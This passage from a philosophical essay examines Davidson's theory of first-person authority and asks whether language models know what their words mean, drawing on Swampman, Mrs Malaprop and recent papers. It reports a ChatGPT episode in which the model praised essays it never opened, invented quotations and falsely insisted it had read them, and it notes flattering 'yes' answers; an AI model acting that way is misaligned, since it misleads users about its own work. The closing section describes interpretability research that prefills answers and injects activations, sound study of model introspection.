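Ludwig later made a stronger charge with Ernie Lepore, against Davidson's thesis that a fully informed interpreter could discover everything about what a speaker means. Gross examines two arguments from their 2005 book that this thesis conflicts with first-person authority. According to one, an interpreter knows that there is a tree in front of him partly by knowing how things look to him, which is already knowledge of his own mind. He must therefore apply concepts such as belief and experience to himself before he can interpret anybody else, so these concepts cannot exist only to make sense of behaviour.

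Lepore and Ludwig's other argument is that rational agents know their own thoughts without inferring them from behaviour. Suppose two interpretations fit all of Ana's behaviour equally well. Davidson would say there is no further fact about which is right. But Ana has a view of her own thoughts that doesn't depend on her behaviour. Lepore and Ludwig conclude that one interpretation might still be right and the other wrong, in which case the interpreter has missed something.

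Gross replies that evidence can be enough to establish a fact without being the only way to know it. Fingerprints may prove who opened a safe, but the person who opened it knows without them. In the same way, an interpreter's evidence might establish everything Ana means even if she never consults it. Davidson's thesis implies only that what she knows cannot contradict a complete interpretation, and Gross finds nothing in either argument to show that her knowledge ever does.

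He illustrates this with an example adapted from Davidson. A speaker calls something green when her interpreter expected her to call it blue. The interpreter can conclude that she is wrong about its colour, or that her word "green" also covers bluish shades. If nothing else favours one conclusion over the other, the speaker can't settle the matter by saying, "By 'green' I mean green, not green or bluish," because the interpreter can take "green" in that sentence either way too. Davidson held that both interpretations then capture what she knows, much as Fahrenheit and Celsius both capture the temperature.

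Gross's reply succeeds in showing that Davidson can consistently allow direct self-knowledge, though Gross accepts that Davidson's attempt to explain such knowledge may still fail. Researchers can copy a language model's weights and record every step of its computation, so they can in principle find out whatever there is to know about its use of words. By the same reasoning as in Gross's reply, this doesn't show that the model could know its own meanings only in the way the researchers do, but it also gives no reason to think that the model knows them in some other way.

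Gross suspects that the trouble for Davidson's thesis comes instead from psycholinguistics and neuroscience, which can uncover facts about a person's language that she cannot report and that an interpreter would not find by watching her. The "rabbit" feature is similar evidence, since neither Claude's words nor the circumstances revealed it at the time.

### Getting one's words right

If direct self-knowledge is possible on Davidson's view, does his argument show that speakers have it? Ludwig accepts, with some qualifications, that anyone who speaks a language is interpretable, and that a speaker is interpretable only if she is mostly right about what her words mean. But he thinks that being interpretable doesn't explain her knowledge, just as needing a hand to make a fist doesn't explain why you have a hand.

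One could say instead that she knows what her words mean because she speaks a language. Ludwig answers that knowing what one's words mean is part of what we understand by speaking a language, so this explanation appeals to nothing more basic than the fact it is supposed to explain. He concludes that we can use direct self-knowledge to say what a rational agent is, but should not expect to explain it by anything more basic.

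Fricke doubts Davidson's inference from getting one's words right to knowing what they mean, which Ludwig concedes. In 1987 Davidson described a speaker who "knows what she means, i.e. is getting her own language right". Fricke accepts Davidson's case that an interpretable speaker must generally get her words right, because what they mean depends on what she uses them to say. But he thinks the step from this to knowledge needs an argument, and that Davidson never gives one. Someone who gets her words right says what she means, but she may have no opinion about what that is.

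He offers a few examples. A man who trusts Einstein says "E = mc²" and holds it true, but doesn't understand it. Small children use some sentences correctly before they know, in any interesting sense, what they mean. Thöle's example is a person who talks in his sleep. None of these quite settles the matter. The man relies on physicists for the meaning of his formula, and nobody could speak that way all the time. The sleep-talker presumably knows his language and is just not using that knowledge. Fricke says he doesn't need the examples, because it was up to Davidson to show that someone who uses words correctly also knows what they mean.

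Ludwig and Fricke disagree about what the stranger with the fish needs to be consistent. According to Ludwig, he must know what he believes about the thing in his hand, what he intends, and how he has used "kel" before. Otherwise nothing would guarantee that he used the right word. Ludwig thinks this makes Davidson's explanation circular, because the speaker needs self-knowledge before he can be consistent. Fricke holds that radical interpretation would work just as well on people who had no beliefs about their own beliefs.

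Fricke seems right about consistency. A toddler says "dog" when dogs appear because she sees dogs, and she doesn't first have to notice that she believes there is one. But Davidson also requires the speaker to intend her hearer to understand her in a certain way, and people usually know what they intend. Fricke suggests that this may be the real reason we know what we mean. If so, Davidson has the order wrong, because our knowledge of what we mean comes from our authority about our own intentions.

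Fricke also argues that a person could be interpretable and yet wrong about most of her own beliefs, because beliefs about her own beliefs are only a small part of all her beliefs. People with no medical training may usually be wrong about what causes their illnesses, and we understand them perfectly well. They could be just as bad at reporting what they believe, and we would still understand them.

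This objection applies to the gardener's chatbot. Suppose it always spaces the dates two weeks apart when it writes "biweekly", but tells anyone who asks that "biweekly" means twice a week. The gardener should then presume that it uses the word correctly in its schedules, and water every two weeks. She has no similar reason to accept its explanation. Davidson's argument supports a presumption that speakers use their own words correctly. It needs the step that Fricke rejects to support a presumption that they also correctly describe what they mean. We seldom notice the difference with people, because their explanations of common words mostly match how they use them.

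### The experience of meaning something

Smith accepts that speakers must know what they mean, but complains that Davidson never says how. Davidson does give a substantial explanation of how people know their own minds without interpreting themselves, which is that they know what they mean by their words. But when the question is how they know what they mean, again without interpreting themselves, he replies that they could not be speakers if they didn't. Smith thinks this answers a sceptic who doubts that speakers have this knowledge, but nobody had raised that doubt, and the reply doesn't explain what puts speakers in a position to know what they mean.

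Smith says this leaves the speaker like someone trying to read a label on his own forehead without a mirror. Interpreters can see which description fits him because they can see what he does. His behaviour fits the description, but that doesn't tell him what the description is. Smith believes the missing element is the speaker's own experience of understanding. When someone talks to us in a language we know, we can't help hearing what the words mean. After reading "Fruit flies like a banana", we may suddenly notice a second way to take "Time flies like an arrow", although the words haven't changed.

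Smith admits that it is hard to explain this self-knowledge by appealing to the experience of meaning something. If we describe that experience in terms of a speaker's intentions and other conscious attitudes, we assume the self-knowledge we wanted to explain. If we describe it in terms of unconscious processing in the brain, it is unclear why the speaker should know anything as a result. Smith thinks he can escape the dilemma for grammar, because a string of words is grammatical for me if my own language system can give it a structure. What a word means doesn't depend on me in that way, and he says we still lack a satisfying account of how we know it.

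Smith (2006), in *Davidson, Interpretation and First-Person Constraints on Meaning*, tries to supply part of the answer from Davidson's later work on what he called triangulation, in which a child and an adult respond to the same object and to each other's responses. Smith adds that both are having experiences and attending to the object together. When the adult says "dog" in front of a dog, the child gives the sound a meaning for herself rather than simply picking up one it already has. Because they are attending to the same animal, she gives it the meaning the adult has in mind. From then on she takes other people's words to mean what she would mean by them. Smith compares this to seeing someone glance round and turning to look the same way. We cannot have the other person's experience, but our own is usually a good guide to it.

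Ludwig has a related worry, though he says he wishes he could state it more clearly. As far as Davidson's argument goes, a being with beliefs but no consciousness would know its own mind as well as we know ours. Ludwig finds this incredible. We know far more about our mental lives when we are awake than in dreamless sleep, yet a sleeping person still knows her language and, in the sense that matters to Davidson, which sentences she holds true.

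Smith is right that Davidson leaves the "how" question unanswered, and Hossein Khani, who defends Davidson, agrees that it is still open. The further claim that experience answers it is much less secure. People can have a vivid sense of understanding and be wrong, as when someone sings the wrong words to a song for years. Smith accepts that an impression of meaning is not enough for knowledge. His story about the child explains how words come to have a meaning for her better than it explains how she knows, years later, which meaning she had in mind.

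If Smith and Ludwig are right, a language model might use words that others can interpret and still not know what it means, simply because it has no experiences. There is no agreed test for whether it has any. Davidson's argument doesn't need such a test, because a hearer can find a pattern in someone's words, and rely on it, without settling whether the speaker is conscious.

### Authority that doesn't depend on self-knowledge

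Winokur concludes that a standard version of Davidson's explanation, even with some repairs, can at best show that what people say about their own minds is presumptively true. It doesn't explain direct self-knowledge, which Winokur thinks Davidson sometimes also called first-person authority. This fits the argument, since its premises concern only what hearers must assume to interpret someone.

Winokur offers two Davidsonian accounts to fill the gap, one of what self-knowledge is for and one of where it comes from. He does not infer that people lack direct self-knowledge, or that a follower of Davidson must be silent about it. *Knowing and Expressing Ourselves* (Winokur 2021) also takes up both questions, after first explaining authority without mentioning self-knowledge.

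According to that explanation, called neo-expressivism, a person who says "I'm hungry" or "I want to go home" displays her state of mind. Hearers should defer to her because she has shown them that state, whether or not she also knows she is in it. A chatbot could in principle deserve deference for the same reason. Suppose that whatever led it to space the dates two weeks apart also produces the answer "every two weeks" when the gardener asks. The answer would then display something about how the chatbot was using the word. If the chatbot instead rereads the schedule and makes a likely guess, its answer doesn't display this, even if the guess is correct.

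Even if authority doesn't need self-knowledge, Winokur argues in the dissertation that people need it to deal with one another as thinkers. In his view, it allows them to reason together, act together in complicated ways and interpret speech. When Ana and Ben argue about where to hold a meeting, for example, she can tell him where they disagree only if she knows what she thinks. The presumption of authority can't replace this knowledge, because Ana can't learn what her views are from Ben's presumption that she is right about them.

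Winokur defends constitutivism, the view that self-knowledge is part of the attitudes themselves. If a person meets certain background conditions, believing that it will rain includes knowing that she believes it, and she doesn't need to observe her own mind or infer the belief. Wright and Jane Heal, among others, have held similar views. Fricke raises a difficulty for them. If knowing that I believe something helps to make it true that I believe it, the supposed knowledge seems to produce its own object, whereas knowledge ought to respond to something that is already there. Fricke prefers to ask how a person gets from a belief to the further belief that she has it.

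These views imply different ways a language model could gain the knowledge it may lack. If Fricke is right, a model might first have beliefs and later acquire a reliable way of forming beliefs about them, perhaps through training. If Winokur is right, a system that met the background conditions would not need that second step. If a system did not meet them, training it to say "I believe" more accurately would only improve its reports.

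## Mrs Malaprop and Swampman: what it takes to be a speaker

Mrs Malaprop, a character in Richard Brinsley Sheridan's comedy *The Rivals* (1775), loves long words and often gets them wrong. She says "a nice derangement of epitaphs" when she wants to say "a nice arrangement of epithets", and people understand her anyway. In "A Nice Derangement of Epitaphs", collected in *The Essential Davidson*, Davidson argued that her words literally meant what she wanted them to mean, whatever a dictionary says. If he is right, following the dictionary doesn't make anyone a speaker, and a language model that never misuses a word might still not be one.

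### First meaning and the passing theory

Davidson calls what words literally mean on a particular occasion their first meaning. It comes first because a hearer usually needs it to understand anything else the speaker is doing. When Shakespeare compares someone's bounty to the "foison of the year", for example, a reader can't explain the compliment without knowing that "foison" meant harvest. Ordinarily, a good dictionary gives the first meaning. But first meaning is fixed by how the speaker intends her hearer to understand her, and Mrs Malaprop doesn't intend her words to be understood as the dictionary defines them.

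Davidson distinguishes a prior theory from a passing theory to explain how listeners understand Mrs Malaprop. A hearer's prior theory is how he is prepared to interpret the speaker before she speaks, and his passing theory is how he does interpret her. Suppose a guest meets Mrs Malaprop during a conversation about a poem. On his prior theory, "epitaphs" means inscriptions on tombs. But nobody has mentioned a tomb, and the word sounds like "epithets", so he forms a passing theory on which "epitaphs" means epithets. He has to apply the change consistently, so if she adds that the best epitaphs are short, he should take this to be about epithets too.

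The speaker also has a prior theory, which is the one she believes the hearer is prepared to use, and a passing theory, which is the one she intends him to use. Mrs Malaprop's two theories are the same because she thinks everybody uses "epitaph" as she does. She and the guest start with different prior theories, but they understand each other because they end up with the same passing theory.

Davidson thought that we all do this constantly, for instance when someone uses a nickname we haven't heard before. He argued that two people must share a passing theory to communicate, which they work out on the spot, but that what they learned beforehand may differ. He concluded that there is no such thing as a language, if a language is a set of shared rules that people learn in advance. A model that has learned from trillions of words has a very rich counterpart of a prior theory. To be a speaker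 in Davidson's sense, it would also have to intend its hearer to use a particular passing theory.

But a speaker can't mean just anything. In Lewis Carroll's story, Humpty Dumpty says to Alice, "There's glory for you", and explains that by "glory" he meant a nice knock-down argument. Davidson denies that Humpty Dumpty meant this, because Humpty Dumpty knew Alice couldn't understand him that way, and so couldn't have intended her to. The philosopher Keith Donnellan, accused of holding Humpty Dumpty's theory of meaning, answered that if he ended his reply with "There's glory for you", his readers would know what he meant. Davidson agreed, since those readers had the clues Alice lacked.

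Mrs Malaprop is wrong about what a dictionary would say, a kind of mistake Davidson found philosophically uninteresting. She could also be wrong about her first meaning. Suppose she makes the same remark to a stonemason in a churchyard full of toppled gravestones, while still thinking about the poem. She has given him no clue that she is talking about poetry and has no good reason to think he has one. Since what her words mean depends partly on such clues, she is probably wrong about what she has told him. To have authority about her words, a speaker must intend to be understood in a certain way, but that intention doesn't guarantee that she is right.

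### Does a model intend to be understood?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words have a literal meaning on an occasion only if whoever produces them has the right intentions, and that language models cannot have those intentions. To support the first claim, they imagine that Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying mammal, and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Her hearers can all see that it is a baseball bat, and they naturally take her to mean that. On their interpretation her statement is true, but Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would call it false. If so, the meaning of "bat" depends on what she intended, even when another interpretation is more natural.

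They do not require a conscious intention. Sita has an implicit one if her thought about the animal leads her to say "bat". In their view, nothing in a language model plays this role. The model receives text as numbered tokens, which often don't match whole words, and "bat" has the same number whether it refers to the animal or to a baseball bat. Training teaches the model only to predict tokens. They say that a reader who takes a chatbot's "bat" to mean the animal is pretending that a competent speaker wrote the sentence, as he might if an ant happened to trace it in the sand. They call the result ersatz meaning, and accept that people can learn a great deal from it.

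The argument about token numbers is weak because the computation only starts with those numbers. For each occurrence of a word, the model then computes further numbers that depend on the surrounding words. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, cite evidence that these further numbers vary with fine differences in meaning. A model is therefore likely to be in a different internal state at "bat" when it answers a question about flying mammals than when it discusses baseball, and that state affects what it writes next. By Hattiangadi and Schoubye's undemanding standard, this looks like at least the beginning of an implicit intention.

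They also ask us to imagine a community whose writings have the same patterns of words as ours but mean very different things. A model trained on those writings would end up with the same weights as one trained on ours, so they conclude that its output cannot be sensitive to meaning. But Davidson's two women on Earth and Twin Earth also mean different things by "water", although their brains are exactly alike. If different histories can give different meanings to the words of people with identical brains, identical weights don't prove that a model's words mean nothing.

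Stone and Stojnić reject a different premise of the argument, that meaning requires an intention to communicate. Suppose someone in a quiz wants to say that cats belong to the family Felidae, but by a slip of the tongue says "Rats belong to the family Felidae." She has said something false and loses the point, although she never intended to use the word "rats". In their view, which word a person has used depends on which item her language system selected from its stock of words, and the item's history connects it to a meaning. Models also acquire a stock of words from other users and select from it. Similarly, a chess program makes real chess moves without intending to follow the rules.

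Their view has to account for words like "she", which seem to refer to whoever the speaker has in mind. They argue that rules of language determine what these words refer to as well. One of their examples is "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her." Readers feel that the writer has used the wrong pronoun for Reagan. They can't easily read "her" as Thatcher, although that would make sense and the writer may have meant it.

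Stone and Stojnić have the stronger position in this dispute. They can explain why Sita said something false, since she selected the word for the animal, and they can also explain the slip about rats, which is difficult for anyone who makes meaning depend on intention. But they have shown only that a chatbot's sentences have meanings. They explicitly set aside whether Claude itself means that Madrid is the capital of Spain when it outputs that sentence. A sign that reads "Platform 3 is closed" has a meaning and may be false, but nobody thinks the sign meant anything by it. In the same way, the gardener might work out from the dates what "biweekly" means in her schedule even if no speaker meant anything by it, but only a speaker could have authority over what it means.

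Stone and Stojnić doubt that chatbots have communicative intentions. Training rewards replies that human raters tend to like, and this need not favour conveying any particular proposition. In their example, a user asks which of two claims is right and says which one he favours. A flattering system answers "yes" and then names the correct claim, even when the user favoured the other one, because its training favoured the word "yes". They also point out that someone who forms an intention commits herself to it and stops considering some alternatives, and that it isn't clear a chatbot does this. These are good reasons for caution. But natural selection rewarded our ancestors for reproducing, and we have intentions about many other things, so facts about what training rewards don't settle what a trained system can do.

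The Czech philosopher Petr Koťátko compares Davidson's theory with language models directly. Koťátko (2025), in *Struktura, intence a automatismy řeči* ("Structure, Intentions and Speech Automatisms"), asks how a model could reply to Mrs Malaprop if we credit it with no intentions at all. His procedure goes as follows:

1. The system registers that "derangement" and "epitaphs" are extremely improbable at this point in a conversation about a poem.
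2. It finds words that would be probable there.
3. From these it picks the ones most similar to the words she used, which are "arrangement" and "epithets".
4. It puts them into her sentence and continues from the corrected version, perhaps by asking which epithet she finds most striking.

This procedure does only the hearer's part of what a passing theory does. A system could be excellent at repairing other people's sentences without meaning anything by its own. Koťátko's other example is closer to what a speaker does. Pavel knows that his friend Karel confuses "epigram" with "epitaph". To amuse the company, he says, "Martial wrote brilliant epigrams," hoping that Karel will start talking about tombstones. Koťátko argues that a system without intentions could play the same trick if it had recorded that Karel uses the word oddly and that people react well when such mistakes are exposed.

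Koťátko presents the trick as a difficulty for Davidson. Pavel asserts that Martial wrote epigrams but wants Karel to misunderstand him, so his words don't get their meaning from a match between intention and interpretation. Davidson can answer that the joke works only if the rest of the company understands "epigrams" correctly, and that Pavel intends them to. Davidson would have more trouble if the two friends were alone, because Pavel would want his only hearer to think of epitaphs, and it would be odd to conclude that he had therefore said that Martial wrote epitaphs.

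Koťátko also doubts that communicative intentions separate us from machines, since people often talk without them. Some join a conversation just to avoid being left out, and Molière's doctor piles up learned words to impress his patient. But these cases don't show that intentions are dispensable, since the doctor impresses his patient only because other people use such words to say something.

Evidence that a model chooses its words to suit its hearer would help us decide whether it intends to be understood. Suppose the gardener has mentioned that she waters her ferns "biweekly, on Mondays and Thursdays". If the model then writes "every two weeks" in her schedule instead of "biweekly", it is doing what a considerate speaker would do. Koťátko would say that calculating probabilities might produce the same behaviour, and he may be right. But if the model adjusted its words in this way for many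 hearers and many words, its behaviour would give Davidson little reason to deny that it has intentions, and his remaining objection would be about its past.

### Swampman and "Turing's Test"

In "Knowing One's Own Mind", Davidson imagines that lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while he is standing nearby. It destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, walks out of the swamp, greets Davidson's friends in what sounds like English, moves into his house and seems to write philosophy. Nobody notices any difference. Davidson nevertheless holds that Swampman doesn't recognise the friends, because he has never met them, and doesn't mean anything by "house", because he never learned the word among houses and people who talked about them.

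This fits awkwardly with the example of the stranger and the fish, where being interpretable seemed to be enough for having a meaning, because the friends interpret Swampman easily. Davidson can reply that they interpret him wrongly, since they are mistaken about his past, and that a fully informed interpreter would not make this mistake. But then a hearer can't tell from a conversation alone whether she is talking to a speaker.

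Davidson later drew a similar lesson about computers. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a test. An interrogator sits at two teleprinters, one connected to a woman and the other to a computer, and tries to tell which is which. Turing predicted that by 2000 a computer would have at least a 30 per cent chance of fooling an average interrogator for five minutes. In "Turing's Test" (in *Problems of Rationality*, 2004), Davidson says the prediction was probably right but asks how much such success would tell us about thought.

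As Marcia Cavell summarises his answer in her introduction to the volume, typed replies can show that a computer puts words together correctly, but not that it means anything by them. To find that out, the interrogator would have to see which things in their shared surroundings cause the computer's responses. The computer would also need a history of dealing with such things and with other people. Davidson objected that the test "does not allow enough of what is outside to be observed", not that Turing looked at the computer only from outside.

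Kuczynski (2005), in *Davidson on Turing*, rejects this reasoning. He accepts that a person may need a causal connection with some things to have a concept of them, but denies that rationality itself requires a causal connection with the world. The objection has some force for subjects like arithmetic, because nobody has causal contact with numbers, and a system that proves theorems about them seems to have what it needs to understand them. It has less force for words for physical things, such as "heron", and most of what people ask a chatbot to explain is closer to these than to numbers.

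A model is better placed than Swampman in one respect, because its weights did not come about by coincidence. Training adjusted them on sentences that people wrote, often because they had seen houses and herons. In *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, the philosopher Samuel Wheeler imagines a swamp-LLM, a duplicate of a trained model that came about by accident, without any training. He holds that its output would be neither true nor false, although it would match the real model's word for word. If the speaker is a conversation thread that began five minutes ago, it still has a history of training, because it runs on the trained weights.

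Hattiangadi and Schoubye discuss whether a history of training on text is enough for a model's words to refer to things, using an example adapted from the philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and the language researcher Tal Linzen. Lucy reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and tells her teacher so. Her claim is false, because Gödel proved it, but she still refers to Peano, although she knows of him only from a web page. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a model can refer to him in the same way. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that Lucy at least implicitly intends to use the name as the website did, whereas someone who liked the name and gave it to her pet aardvark would no longer be using it to talk about the mathematician.

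Davidson would also point out that Lucy learned "Peano" from a text, but learned words like "man" and "book" among men and books, with other people there to correct her. A model trained only on text borrows every word it has. Perhaps a speaker can borrow all its words, but Lucy's example doesn't show this, because her other words connect her with the world in the ordinary way.

Training on captioned images brings a model closer to Davidson's triangulation between a learner, another person and a thing. A heron causes the photograph, and a person who recognises the bird writes the caption. Training then changes the weights whenever the model's word for the picture differs from the person's. In Davidson's story, the child and the adult also respond to each other. That exchange is missing here, and the person who wrote the caption may never learn that the model exists.

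A model that acts can come closer still, at least where computers are concerned. It might create a file, try to open it, get an error message and find that it saved the file in the wrong folder. The user can look at the same file and tell the model that it has confused two versions. The model and the user are then responding to the same object and to each other. Such a model arguably meets Davidson's demand for the word "file", but only indirectly for the word "heron". Whether a model meets his demand may therefore vary across its vocabulary, and more of its words may meet it as models work in more surroundings.

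### A name for something new

If a model's words have meaning only because people used them before, the model should not be able to give a meaning to a name it has just made up. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, use this prediction to test the idea that models only pass on what people have written, as libraries and photocopiers do.

Lederman and Mahowald first defend the idea that text can inherit its meaning from the text it was copied from. When a photocopier reproduces a page of a biography, the word "Shakespeare" on the copy refers to the poet, even if the page fell into the machine by accident. New sentences can inherit meaning too. A program might take a sentence about Shakespeare's birth, replace the name with another at random, and print "Barack Obama was born in 1564." Nobody has ever written this sentence, and it is false,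 but it has a meaning because the program copied the words and preserved the structure. If a program that picked single words at random happened to produce a sentence, Lederman and Mahowald would not count the sentence as a whole as meaningful, because it would be a fluke. Language models resemble the program that swaps names, since they reliably turn intelligible training text into intelligible new text.

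Coined names are harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked ChatGPT, running on GPT-4, to choose a historical person, invent an unrelated name for that person and state true facts about them without revealing who it was. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who published a famous pamphlet against the French monarchy, became involved in the Committee of Public Safety during the Terror, and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. Starlight seems to be Robespierre. Presumably no earlier text calls him that, so the name can't have inherited its reference from one.

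In their stronger case, a model draws a new picture out of typed characters, names its parts and then describes the picture using those names. Neither the names nor the parts they refer to existed before. They assumed that models could pass this test, without running it, and asked what would follow.

One could still try to trace the reference back to human intentions. Lederman and Mahowald consider four sources and find a difficulty with each:

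- The people who rated the model's answers in training may have given its words a connection to the world. But a model without this training could probably coin names too.
- Its creators may have intended its words to refer. But suppose one team builds a model to measure the probabilities of sentences, and another builds the same model as a chatbot. It would be odd if only the chatbot's names referred to anything.
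- The user who asked for the name may have intended it to refer to whoever fits the facts. But the same request might have come from a program that generates prompts at random.
- Readers may give the name its reference by how they understand it. This is the option they find most promising, but readers would understand marks left by the wind in just the same way.

It is simpler to say that the model intended "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre. This explanation would also predict how the model would answer further questions about her. Lederman and Mahowald connect it with interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if crediting it with them explains its behaviour well. They conclude that anyone who takes this view seriously should treat coined names as some evidence that models have intentions. They cite Davidson as one of its defenders,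 but he required more than a good explanation of behaviour. Crediting Swampman with Davidson's beliefs would also make his behaviour easy to explain, but Davidson refused to credit him with them.

Wheeler explains how a model's names refer without attributing intentions to the model. The philosopher Steffen Koch holds that a model gets a name's reference from the texts it learned from, as one person gets it from another. Wheeler objects that training uses the texts only as data about which words follow which, much as someone might count the occurrences of "and" in his philosophy books. In his view, a model's names work more like descriptions, which refer to whoever fits them. He holds that the model's sentences are true or false because its designers built it to give true answers, just as a thermostat's reading of 70.3 °F can be true because people designed the thermostat to show the temperature.

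Wheeler's everyday example is a bank's automatic e-mail to "Samuel". He shares the name and an e-mail account with his son. Each message is addressed to one of them in particular, although nobody at the bank was thinking of either when the computer sent it. His account implies that the coined name "Marion Starlight" refers to whoever fits the clues, and that the designers' purpose makes the text about her a set of statements. A follower of Wheeler must then accept the result about the two teams, which Lederman and Mahowald find odd. Wheeler already accepts something like it for the swamp-LLM, where the same output is meaningful or not depending on where the system came from.

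Some of Wheeler's evidence about how ChatGPT works comes from ChatGPT. He recognises that it would be crazy to treat its answers as introspection. By its own account, it was repeating public documents about models of its kind. Such an answer may well be accurate, but any well-read outsider could give it, so it doesn't put the model in the speaker's position.

Stone and Stojnić think a coined name needs no intention in any case. Suppose a friend plays the same game with Paul Barras in mind, but misremembers her history and lists facts about Robespierre. They say her text is still about Robespierre. Even if they are right, she can tell us that she meant Barras and explain where she went wrong, neither of which is in the text.

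Could ChatGPT have told Lederman and Mahowald anything like that? One of its clues fits Robespierre badly, because the abbé Sieyès, who survived the Revolution, wrote the famous pamphlet on behalf of the third estate. The model may have settled on Robespierre from the start and made a mistake about him, or it may not have settled on anyone when it wrote the clue. We can't tell which from the finished text. Researchers could look for an internal sign of Robespierre before the later clues appear, like the feature for "rabbit" in Claude's couplet. They could also rerun the model a hundred times from the end of the pamphlet clue. If many of the continuations described Danton or Sieyès, there would be little reason to think that "Marion Starlight" had meant Robespierre all along.

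### Does the model hold its sentences true?

Davidson's argument also assumes that a speaker holds her sentence true when she utters it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think random sampling sets a model apart from a speaker in this respect. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks a less probable token. When Sita chooses between several ways of giving directions, all of them express what she believes. But the tokens a model might draw can lead to different claims, so the same question may get a true answer one time and a false one the next.

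How much this matters depends on what varies. Suppose the gardener's chatbot is run a hundred times from the same point. If the answer is "every two weeks" ninety-eight times, in slightly different wording, chance has affected little more than the style. If the answer is "every two weeks" fifty-five times and "twice a week" forty-five times, the chatbot doesn't hold either answer firmly true. Davidson's account allows for this, since he says that an interpreter may discover how strongly a speaker holds a sentence true. But the gardener sees only one answer, which may sound equally confident in both cases, whereas Ana could say if she were that undecided.

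Setting the temperature to zero would make the answer the same nearly every time, but it would not make the model any surer, because the software would choose the most probable token whether it led by a wide margin or a tiny one. The token probabilities are therefore better evidence of what a model holds true than the consistency of its answers at that setting.

Sampling also affects when a commitment begins. Once the software has drawn "every two weeks", the model is likely to continue in agreement with those words, and it may defend the answer as firmly as if it had been certain all along. A person can likewise choose a restaurant by tossing a coin and then insist on it, but her insistence is no evidence of what she wanted before the toss.

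Stone and Stojnić analyse at length a conversation with ChatGPT that the writer Amanda Guinzburg published in June 2025. She asked it to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. It praised essays it had not opened, and when she became suspicious, it insisted that it was reading every word and quoted lines she had never written. After she objected again, it said it had been unable to retrieve one of the texts, but still implied that it had read others.

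Stone and Stojnić use the episode to show that chatbots' sentences have meanings, since otherwise we couldn't call ChatGPT's sentences false. The episode also bears on what ChatGPT held true. Davidson says an interpreter identifies beliefs partly by what makes them come and go. If someone believes there is a dog in front of him, the belief should normally depend on whether there is a dog. ChatGPT's statements about its reading depended on how suspicious Guinzburg sounded, while its access to the essays stayed the same. She therefore had no good reason to think it believed any of them. Chatbots have changed a great deal since then, but the same test applies to them. If an answer changes when only the user's tone has changed, it is not evidence of what the model holds true.

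Role-play raises a different doubt. If a user asks a chatbot to play a pirate who thinks the earth is flat, and it says "The earth is flat", it is like the actor who says "Wagner died happy" on stage. We can usually confirm this from what else it says. Davidson stresses that beliefs come in groups, so that a belief about a disease makes sense only together with many others about what diseases are. The pirate's opinion has few such connections. When the user ends the role-play and asks for the shortest route from London to Tokyo, the chatbot gives one that assumes a round earth.

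One might object that the helpful assistant is only another role, since training instilled it. The actor has a life offstage, where we can find out what he really thinks about Wagner, but a model that stops playing a pirate goes back to being the assistant. But if nothing behind the assistant could disagree with it, it is hard to say what calling it "only" a role adds. An actor who never left the stage, planned his day by his lines and changed those lines when he found evidence against them would no longer be pretending.

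Davidson's approach suggests judging the assistant by the same evidence. If it says that "biweekly" means every two weeks, sets dates and reminders to match, and corrects a date that doesn't fit, the gardener has good reason to treat it as holding that sentence true. She can't assume the same in another conversation, where someone may have told the model to play a gardener who mixes up his dates.

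## A word put into the model's answer by someone else

On Davidson's account, a speaker normally knows what she means without inferring it from what she says and does. This is hard to test on Ana, because nobody can change what she has just said. But a developer can change a language model's answer by prefilling it, which means inserting words that the model then continues from as if it had written them. If the model explains an inserted word just as it explains its own words, it is probably reading its answers as a hearer would.

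### How a model's own words come back to it

Suppose a user asks a model which word comes to mind when it reads "The painting hung crookedly on the wall." The network gives "frame" the highest probability, and the software samples that token and adds it to the conversation. The network then processes "frame" as input, just as it processed the user's words.

The network's only information about which token the software drew is the token it receives as input. If a developer prefills the answer with "bread" in place of the software's draw, the network receives "bread" just as it would after an unlucky draw. In a standard transformer, the same tokens in the same order produce the same activations, the numbers the network computes at each position. Chat software adds markers that show whose turn it is, but they record only which turn the text is in, and a developer can write inside the model's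 turn.

So no tag marks a sentence as the model's own. Suppose "bread" had one chance in ten thousand of being chosen, and the software drew it. The transcript would be identical to the prefilled one, so the model would be exactly as likely to say that it had meant the word. No training could teach it to tell the two cases apart using only the transcript. If the developer had inserted "frame", the insertion would have left no trace.

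The model may still be able to read "bread" differently from a stranger. Each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, so inserting "bread" cannot change the activations before it. The activations just before the word still favour "frame", and later positions can draw on them. If the user asks whether the model meant to say "bread", the network therefore has the information needed to detect a mismatch. Someone reading a printout lacks that information, but a second run of the same weights on the same transcript would have it.

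People notice their own slips in a similar way. The quiz contestant who says "rats" instead of "cats" may catch the mistake at once because "rats" isn't what she was about to say, and she doesn't need to work out that "cats" would have been a better answer. Whether models ever do the same is an empirical question.

### Planting "bread" in the earlier activations

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) tested this at Anthropic on nine Claude models, from Haiku 3 to Opus 4.1, and on variants trained not to refuse requests. He gave each model a sentence, asked what word the sentence brought to mind, and prefilled the answer with a random word. In the next turn he asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" The models typically answered that it was an accident.

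That reply proves little, since any reader can see that "bread" is an odd response to a crooked painting. The model might have reread the sentence and inferred what it would have said, or it might have used what it had computed before the word appeared. To separate these explanations, Lindsey changed the earlier activations and left the text alone.

To get a pattern of activations that stood for bread, he recorded the model's activations when it was about to respond to "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average activations for a hundred other words. He then ran the prefilled conversation again, adding the pattern while the model processed the sentence about the painting. This made Opus 4.1 more likely to say that it had meant "bread". Lindsey measured the change over 50 sentence-word pairs, using another Claude model to sort the replies by whether Opus 4.1 claimed or disowned the word.

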